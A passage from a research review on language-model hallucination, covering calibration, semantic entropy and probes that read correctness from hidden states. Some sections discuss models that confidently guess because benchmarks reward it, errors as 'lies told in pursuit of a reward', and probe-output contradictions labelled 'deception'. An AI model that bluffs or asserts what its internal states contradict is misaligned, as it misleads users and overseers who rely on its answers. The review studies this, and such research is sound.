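The theorem also doesn't rule out that a model has information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In the invented world, the model's probabilities show which 20 people are missing from its training data, even though they don't show the right dates for those people. The model puts all of its probability on one date for a person in that data and spreads it over 365 dates for a person who isn't. Kalai and Vempala consider their result consistent with evidence that models can detect their own hallucinations, since even an ideal predictor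 would hallucinate if it were optimized only to predict text.

### The incentive to guess

Post-training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails because developers select models by their scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, guessing someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong.

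Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent of the questions, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 percent, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions, against −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

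*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero. If *t* is 0.75, an error loses three points. The expected score for answering is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for a model with an 80 percent chance of being right, and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for one with a 70 percent chance. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above the target.

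Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried such instructions on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models of late 2025. The models abstained more as the stated penalty for an error rose, but still too rarely. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, the score for never answering. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score. The experiment shows which methods score well under a given rule, but not how a model would behave if developers trained it under that rule from the start.

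Figures for 2026 models suggest that how often models abstain still varies widely. The website Live in the Future cites a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis in which hallucination rates were 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates presumably measure how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than abstaining, out of the questions it fails to answer correctly. They cannot be shares of all questions, because the site also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57 percent. The figures are a rough guide at best, since the site is a secondary source and all three models have newer successors.

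### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by the model's confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. When the groups are the same size, the expected calibration error is the average of these gaps. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and gets four of the first five and two of the second five right. The gaps are |0.9 − 0.8| = 0.1 and |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.2, so the expected calibration error is 0.15.

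A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its calibration error would be zero, because six of the ten are right. Its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level, whereas the miscalibrated model in the example has an AUROC of about 0.71. Calibration indicates that a model's probabilities carry information about which answers are right only when its confidence also varies between questions.

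In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the probabilities of three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated on question answering, and reported "a relatively emphatic no". Two years later, larger models gave a different result.

### Kadavath and colleagues' experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but it depended heavily on format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced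 both accuracy and calibration, because the model tended not to choose it. The model was evidently better at comparing the given options than at recognising that all of them were wrong.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" introduced a measure called P(True) for open questions. The model writes an answer, then receives the question and that answer and chooses between "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "True". For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50 percent. Examples improved its calibration more than its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts also helped, especially with short answers. For models of every size, the answers of smaller models were easier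 to judge.

P(True) measures how well the model assesses a finished answer, and leaves open whether the same information was present while the model was writing.

Their other measure, P(IK), for "I know", estimates from the question alone how often the model would answer correctly. The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added a small output to the model, and trained the whole network to make this estimate. They then tested it on new trivia questions and on other kinds of task. In a second experiment, they trained on four of the tasks, leaving out only the mathematical word problems, and ran the tests again. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

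| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of the ability therefore carried over to new tasks, but with large losses, and calibration carried over less well. On passage completion, the model trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything. However, P(IK) responded sensibly to evidence in the prompt. It was 18 percent for a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013 and rose to 78 percent when the experimenters added a Wikipedia article containing the answer. Misleading hints to word problems distorted it somewhat.

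P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, the team trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and compared them on trivia questions that only one answered correctly. Each model gave an average P(IK) of 0.46 to 0.48 to the questions that only it got right, and about 0.41 to those that only the other got right. General difficulty alone would not produce this difference, but the gap is small, so difficulty may still account for much of what P(IK) measures.

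### Calibration after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues also tested versions of their models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours answers that people prefer. These versions seemed badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three tests. Changing the temperature adds no information, so the scores from which the probabilities are computed must still have contained most of the information needed for calibration.

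OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. It plots the model's confidence in each option against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The points lie near the diagonal that marks perfect calibration before post-training but depart from it significantly afterwards. Post-training made calibration worse but greatly improved the model's truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA. This fits the theory, although Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice exam differs from the kind in their proof.

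Calibration varies across models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93 percent of the time on US medical exam questions where it assigned its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time at a similar probability.

More recent work links the damage to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind current reasoning models. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attributes it to an update rule that depends only on whether an answer earned the reward, not on how confident the model was. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, add that existing training methods designed to preserve calibration still leave models overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question. The conversational format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*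 (2026) cites a finding that chat models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, a difference that cannot come from evidence about whether the answer is true.

### Semantic entropy

For free-form answers, the probability of a particular string is a poor guide to confidence, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the spread of meanings instead. Their procedure has three steps:

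1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments.
2. Group answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model decides.
3. Add up the probability *P*(*c*) of each group *c* and compute the entropy, SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can stand in for *P*(*c*). In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly with a mutation called KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly with G12D. Suppose six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names an unrelated protein. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, however varied the wording, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had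 different meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wording, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the final hidden state. The step that groups answers by meaning sometimes fails. For a question about when a television service launched, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so the method overstated the uncertainty.

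The method catches arbitrary errors, where another random draw could have produced a different answer. Farquhar and colleagues call only these errors "confabulations". The method misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model answers "Chicago" ten times out of ten when asked where Obama was born, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as when it consistently gives the correct capital of France. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) states that agreement between samples indicates correctness when right answers cluster and wrong ones scatter.

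Farquhar and colleagues attribute consistent errors to different mechanisms, such as false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies told in pursuit of a reward. The distinction is plausible, but their evidence is behavioural. They compared sampled answers and did not trace how the model produced either kind of error. Semantic entropy is also calculated for each question rather than each answer, so the six right answers and four wrong ones in the sotorasib example share a score of 0.90.

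### Why calibration extends to meanings

Pretraining doesn't explicitly reward a model for having well-calibrated confidence in the meaning of its answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why base models acquire it anyway. Suppose that when 70 percent of a model's samples agree on an answer, that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could then predict text better by shifting some probability away from its most common answer in those cases. If that adjustment is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it during pretraining.

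The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. It has to predict, for example, that about 70 percent of its answers would amount to "Paris", but not which answer is correct. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would improve it. They have only partial proofs that pretraining finds every easy improvement and that this one is easy.

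They tested the theory in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers. They took the most common meaning as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Model size made little difference to calibration, unlike in Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice results.

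Post-training often made models overconfident, but the effect depended on the type of training. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained only to imitate good answers remained fairly well calibrated, while the version further trained on preferences between answers did not. The theory predicts this difference because only imitation uses the same kind of loss as pretraining.

Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics. The theory suggests this happens because a model that has to work through a problem usually cannot predict its final answer at the start. Base models became underconfident because, on easy problems, their most common answer was nearly always right even though many individual samples were wrong. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on one set of mathematics problems and overconfident on a harder set.

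To test the proposed explanation more directly, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to output the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Where this was easy to learn, the model tended to be well calibrated. The result is a correlation from one model family and one set of problems, but it connects calibration to information available before the answer begins.

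### What a calibrated probability shows about mechanism

Different next-token probabilities require different hidden states. If a base model is calibrated and its confidence varies from question to question, the hidden states that produce its right answers must, on average, favour one answer more strongly than those that produce its wrong answers. This contradicts the claim that right and wrong answers never differ internally, but it is what one would expect if the same components produce both kinds of answer in different states.

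Calibration provides much less support for an *extra signal* of correctness. Strength of recall could explain all of the calibration, since a model that recalls one answer strongly will put most of its probability on that answer without any separate record of whether it is right. The same explanation fits the predictions of P(IK) and the experiment on Qwen models. In both cases, researchers trained additional weights to predict how the model would answer, and strength of recall may be enough to make those predictions.

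Calibration also does not distinguish between answers given with equal confidence. If a calibrated model gives ten answers with a probability of 0.7 each, about three are wrong, but the probability does not show which ones. A memorised falsehood may be among them, or may have a probability close to 1. Poor calibration in a post-trained model does not prove that its hidden states have lost the relevant information. A simple change in temperature can improve calibration, which suggests that the information may remain.

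## Reading correctness from hidden states

A model's hidden states may hold information about correctness that its output probabilities do not show. Researchers have used probes to look for this information since 2022, and the probes usually separate true statements from false ones, or correct answers from incorrect ones, much better than chance. The meaning of this result depends on how the researchers found the direction the probe uses and on whether the model was reading a text or writing its own answer.

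### Two kinds of probe

The simplest probe takes the average hidden state for true statements, μ⁺, and the average for false ones, μ⁻, and uses the difference as the truth direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Once the data are shifted so that their overall mean is zero, the probe gives a hidden state *h* the score σ(θ·*h*). A logistic probe has the form σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), and training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise a loss:

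*L* = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if statement *i* is true and 0 if it is false, and *p*ᵢ is the probe's score for it. The loss is large when a false statement gets a high score or a true one gets a low score.

The two methods can find different directions even when both classify every statement correctly. In a hypothetical model, each hidden state consists of only two numbers. A true statement adds (2, 0) to the state, and a false one subtracts it. A statement about a European city also adds (1, 1), and one about a South American city subtracts it.

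| Sentence | Label | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 1) |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (1, −1) |
| Paris is in Italy | false | (−1, 1) |
| Lima is in Chile | false | (−3, −1) |

The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference is (4, 0), which points along the truth axis. Logistic training instead converges to the direction (1, −1) because it leaves the widest gap between the classes. The first number minus the second is 2 for both true sentences and −2 for both false ones.

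The difference matters when an experimenter wants to change the state as well as read it. Adding (4, 0) to "Paris is in Italy" gives (3, 1), the state for "Paris is in France". To give the same sentence a typical true score on the logistic probe, the experimenter adds (2, −2) and gets (1, −1), the state for "Lima is in Peru". This edit changes the continent as well as the truth value. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this weakness of logistic probes and recommend the difference of means for interventions.

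### The first truth directions

The earliest of the well-known methods needs no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wrote each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They subtracted the average state of each group, so that the probe could not simply read the last word, and then trained it to give the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimise

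[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The second penalizes the trivial solution of assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This method, contrast-consistent search, was right 71.2 percent of the time on average over ten datasets and five models. The models' own outputs were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 percent of the time. Burns and colleagues also placed wrongly answered questions before the prompt to try to make the models answer wrongly more often. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy on that model did not fall. This suggests, from a single model, that a model's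 states can stay informative while its outputs get worse. The method's loss does not refer to truth, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the method may pick up some other prominent feature.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels and a small neural network instead of a single direction. They expected to find a signal because a model that has written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to continue by calling this a misconception, so representing the sentence as false would help it predict the next words. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71 percent for OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for Llama-2-7b. When asked directly, with worked examples, OPT-6.7b scored at most 57 percent on any topic. Levinstein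 and Herrmann later found that these probes failed on negated sentences. The probes remain in use, and *LUMOS* (2026) adapts them to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and picking the highest.

Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. Accuracy dropped to between 56 and 64 percent, depending on the layer, and the best AUROC was 0.76. The probe classified about 70 percent of the sentences as true, although just under half were. A stricter threshold raised the best accuracy to 71 percent. The drop is consistent with the concern that a model's own errors are harder to detect than falsehoods made by swapping entries in a table.

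Their paper also explains how a model could write a sentence that it would classify as false a moment later. The model writes one token at a time and cannot take any back. GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is wrong. "Smallest" was plausible when people still counted Pluto as a planet, but few true endings can follow it. In such a case, the information that the sentence is false may not exist until the sentence is nearly complete.

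Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, changed the signal as well as reading it. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA questions and the benchmark's own true and false answers. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy on held-out pairs. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs in a direction associated with true answers at every token the model generated. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

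The truthfulness score somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and Li and colleagues report that stronger steering makes the model less helpful. They also report a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of their probes and that of the model's own answers. That comparison is uneven, because random guessing would classify half of the supplied answers correctly but wouldn't produce a correct written answer half of the time. The steering results show that these directions can change what the model writes, but not that the model relies on them when it isn't being steered.

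### Causal tests of statement truth

Marks and Tegmark came closer to testing reliance, but on a narrower task. They gave Llama-2 models a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label. In one example, the new statement placed Chicago in Canada, and they replaced some of the model's hidden states with those from a prompt that said "Toronto" instead. Replacing three groups of hidden states affected the label. One group was over the city's name, and another was over the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write its label. The third was over the statement's last word and full stop, where one would expect a summary of the whole sentence.

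They added the truth direction to this third group for false statements, subtracted it for true ones, and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treats a false statement exactly as it treats true ones, or the reverse. Directions from sentences about cities and their negations, tested on Spanish vocabulary, gave these effects:

| Model and direction | False made true | True made false |
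|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2-13B, logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-70B, difference of means | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama-2-70B, logistic probe | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary sentences about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in the smaller model.

True sentences also tend to be probable, so Marks and Tegmark tried to separate the two properties. They trained additional probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where the false sentence is the more probable one, as with "The city of Paris is not in France", so the truth probes detected more than plausibility. Yet intervening on the 13B model with the plausibility direction, computed by difference of means, still had effects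 of 0.70 and 0.54. They could not fully explain this, though truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the vocabulary sentences. Some of the causal effect may therefore come from plausibility.

The causal evidence also comes from a model labelling statements that someone else had written, and Marks and Tegmark explicitly leave out the correctness of answers to questions. All the probes described so far, including Li and colleagues', were trained and tested on supplied texts, except for the 245 sentences from OPT-6.7b, so they measure whether a statement is true. Li and colleagues' steering, however, acted on the model's own answers.

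Some later papers with "hallucination" in their titles also tested models on supplied answers. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, gave Llama-2 models questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, each followed by a right or wrong answer. The final hidden state moved further from its position at the end of the question when the answer was right. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 for linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the benchmark supplied every answer.

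### The token where the answer appears

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied answer correctness directly in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They had four models write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes on the hidden states to predict the mark. Their main finding was that the probes worked best at the tokens containing the answer itself. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the answer is "Hartford", the only word that determines whether the response is correct. Earlier studies had usually probed the last token of the response or of the question.

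The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, on mathematics and on WinoBias, a test of whom a pronoun refers to.

| Source of the score | Trivia | WinoBias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True), asked about the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
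| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The signal is already strong just after the question, weakens as the response begins, peaks at the answer, then drops and partly recovers towards the end. A state at the end of the question can reflect only how likely the model is to answer correctly, because the model has not yet chosen an answer. The stronger signal at the answer token suggests that the state there also reflects which answer the model chose. The probe's advantage over output scores is not always large. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia, the probe reached 0.83, while using the lowest token score reached 0.79.

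The probes did not generalize well across tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually beat chance but rarely beat the output scores, which need no training. Their measure was also generous, since it gave a probe that ranked answers backwards the same credit as one that ranked them correctly. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness. Such signals would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

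### Predicting the type of error

Orgad and colleagues tested whether hidden states distinguish consistent errors from arbitrary ones. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to predict the pattern from the hidden states of a single greedy answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probes identified questions with more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84, and questions the model consistently answered correctly with an AUROC of 0.82. For questions where the same wrong answer came up at least half of the time, the AUROC was only 0.67, and 0.59 for the base version of Mistral.

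The probes' weak results on consistent errors are what we would expect if they mostly registered how strongly the model favoured one answer, because a consistent error would then look much like a consistent success. The probes still performed above chance on these errors, so this may not be the whole explanation, but the results point towards right and wrong answers coming from the same components in different states.

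However, when Orgad and colleagues used the correctness probe to choose among the 30 answers, it chose better than greedy decoding on all three tasks. The probe added little when the model mostly answered correctly. When right and wrong answers competed, or the model was mostly wrong but occasionally right, it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. These gains are so large partly because of how the groups are defined. If most of the sampled answers are the same wrong one, choosing the most common answer always fails, and any method that sometimes picks a rarer one will look good by comparison. Still, a probe that merely followed the model's preferences could not have improved on them, so for some questions the hidden states evidently favoured the right answer when the model usually wrote a wrong one.

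### Knowledge that never reaches the output

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this observation into a definition. They take a question, a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and any method of scoring answers that uses the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is

*K* = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

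*K* is essentially an AUROC for a single question. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, including P(True), while an internal score may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, the lowest of the six. "Volvo" outranked three of the wrong answers, so *K* was 3/8. P(True) ranked five pairs correctly, and a linear probe on the hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

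The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one from the dataset if it had not come up. The probe beat every external score for all three main models and all four kinds of question. The average gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama-3-8B to 48 percent for Mistral-7B and 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B. These gaps are relative, so a rise in *K* from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 percent. A smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B found a gap of 12.5 percent, so larger models can have hidden knowledge too, but one larger model is not enough to establish a trend.

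For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. Yet for 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked a correct answer that the model had never produced above every wrong one. A probe that ranked answers only by probability could not do this, because an answer that does not appear in 1,000 samples is very improbable. Gekhman and colleagues also kept any subject or answer from appearing in both the training and test questions, so the probe could not have learned the facts from its training.

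Letting the probe choose from 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2 percent with greedy decoding to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Gekhman and colleagues compare the extreme cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Someone who can't recall an actor's name may still recognise it when a friend suggests it. Similarly, the probe reads a hidden state formed after the model has been shown both the question and a candidate answer, so a high score for "Volvo Buses" does not establish that the model represented that answer while it was writing "BMW". Whether the probe's advantage amounts to knowledge is disputed, and researchers published a direct challenge in October 2026.

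### Signals before the answer begins

Some signals of correctness are present before the model writes anything. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, gave models unfinished statements about films, songs, cities and football players, such as one that breaks off just before the name of a film's director. They trained a logistic probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model could recall the missing fact. For Gemma-2-2B, the probe was 82 percent accurate, compared with 51 percent for a baseline, and the probe's AUROC was 0.90. Accuracy levelled off from about the fifth layer. In the smallest model they tested, with 70 million parameters, the probe did no better than the baseline.

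This differs from recognising whole subjects as familiar or unfamiliar, because the model could supply some facts but not others for about half of the 3,669 people, places and works in the data. The signal persisted after small changes to the prompt, with accuracy of 79 percent when an irrelevant sentence came first and about 80 percent when the name was in quotation marks. Accuracy fell to 65 percent when other facts about the same subject came first.

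Tamoyan and colleagues, however, labeled facts by how highly the model ranked their tokens, not by whether it answered correctly. They called a fact known if most of its tokens ranked among the model's top 500 predictions, and forgotten if most fell in the bottom 30 percent of the vocabulary. A correct token ranked 400th therefore counts towards a fact being known, although the model would almost never write it. Separating facts whose tokens rank fairly high from facts whose tokens rank very low is easier than separating right answers from near misses. A probe could also partly succeed by learning that some kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in, are easier than others. Tamoyan and colleagues say they do not know which components produce the signal or use it.

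A test with ordinary right and wrong answers gave weaker results. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used six models' internal states at the first output token to predict whether their answers were correct, with about 75 percent accuracy. How much this improves on guessing depends on how often the model is right. On trivia, predictions from hidden states were 78 percent accurate for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 76 and 70 percent, and asking the model how confident it was in its answer did slightly better, at 79 percent.

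### When the probe and the output disagree

If a probe says "false" while the model says "true", it is tempting to conclude that the model is concealing what it knows. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions. They distinguished three patterns:

- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
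- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model's output on others.
- *"Deception"*: both are confident, they disagree, and the probe is right. The quotation marks are deliberate, since the researchers make no claim about intentions.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with 95 percent confidence when asked whether Sting is a police officer. The case counts as confabulation if the probe assigns "no" a probability of 55 percent, and as "deception" if it assigns "no" 95 percent.

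Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets. Probes were more accurate than outputs on average, but mainly because they were better calibrated when the answer was uncertain. "Deception" appeared in significant numbers only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, and there the probe was often the one that was wrong. The models' outputs on CREAK were also right only about half the time, which is chance level. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format and suspect that a better one would have changed the results, so many of the apparent contradictions may be due to a poor prompt.

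Averaging the probe's probability with the model's own improved on the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, accuracy was 84.1 percent from the output, 88.6 percent from the probe and 90.5 percent from both. The output must therefore have contained some information that the linear probe missed. This counts against the view that the hidden states contain a complete record of the truth and the output distorts it. The experiments predate current models, which developers train far more heavily after pretraining. Contradictions of the deceptive kind could be more common in these newer models.

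### What a decodable signal would establish

Taken at face value, the studies of answer correctness show that something inside a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. They also go further than calibration, which reflects only how strongly a model favours its answer. When a probe ranks a right answer first even though the model almost never writes it, the probe picks up information that the output probabilities do not express, as we would expect if there were an extra signal of correctness.

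Probes that predict correctness may instead be detecting how well a model recalls a fact, which hidden states could reflect more fully than the output does. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge and not truthfulness, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. If either is right, a probe could score well without detecting correctness itself.

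A real signal of correctness might still have no effect on the answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override mechanisms favouring truth, but they did not trace either. The interventions on truth directions changed how a model labelled statements it was given, or artificially pushed its answers towards truth. To show that the signal guides ordinary answers, an experimenter would have to remove it while a model answers questions and find that the answers, or the model's willingness to give them, change as the signal predicts.

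## What the probes detect once confounds are removed

A probe could also predict correctness without detecting it by using properties other than strength of recall. Right answers may be worded differently from wrong ones, have higher probabilities or belong to easier questions. Hidden states carry information about all of these properties, and a classifier will use whatever separates its training examples. Researchers test for such confounds by building a detector that uses only the suspected cue and measuring how much better the probe performs.

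### Cues in the wording

Some test sets reveal the answer in the prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 hallucination detectors on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on eleven other models, using six sets of questions. In four of the sets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. As a control, the paper includes a baseline that only compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, without access to the model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B on four of the six sets.

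| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word comparison | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, reads how the hidden state changes between four of the upper layers. It did very well on HaluEval, but the word comparison did slightly better. When they reran DRIFT on HaluEval with freely written answers, its AUROC fell to 0.62. The word comparison has an unfair advantage because it uses the reference answer, which no detector has in practice. Its high score shows that the text contains a shortcut, but not that every probe uses it. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was close to chance on the same data.

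RAGTruth and HaluBench contain freely written answers. On HaluBench, both probes scored about 0.91, well above the word comparison. On RAGTruth, where the answers draw on retrieved documents, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but in their full results one method scored 0.39 and another, which measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, scored 0.78. Most methods were still near chance. An error in RAGTruth is a departure from the supplied documents, so a probe that responds to weak recall of facts may have little to detect there.

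The HaluBench result is also narrower than it looks. HaluBench is a published collection with fixed labels, so the twelve models were presumably reading answers that other models had written. If so, the result is evidence more about statement truth than about answer correctness. The signal also did not carry over to other data, as a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five sets.

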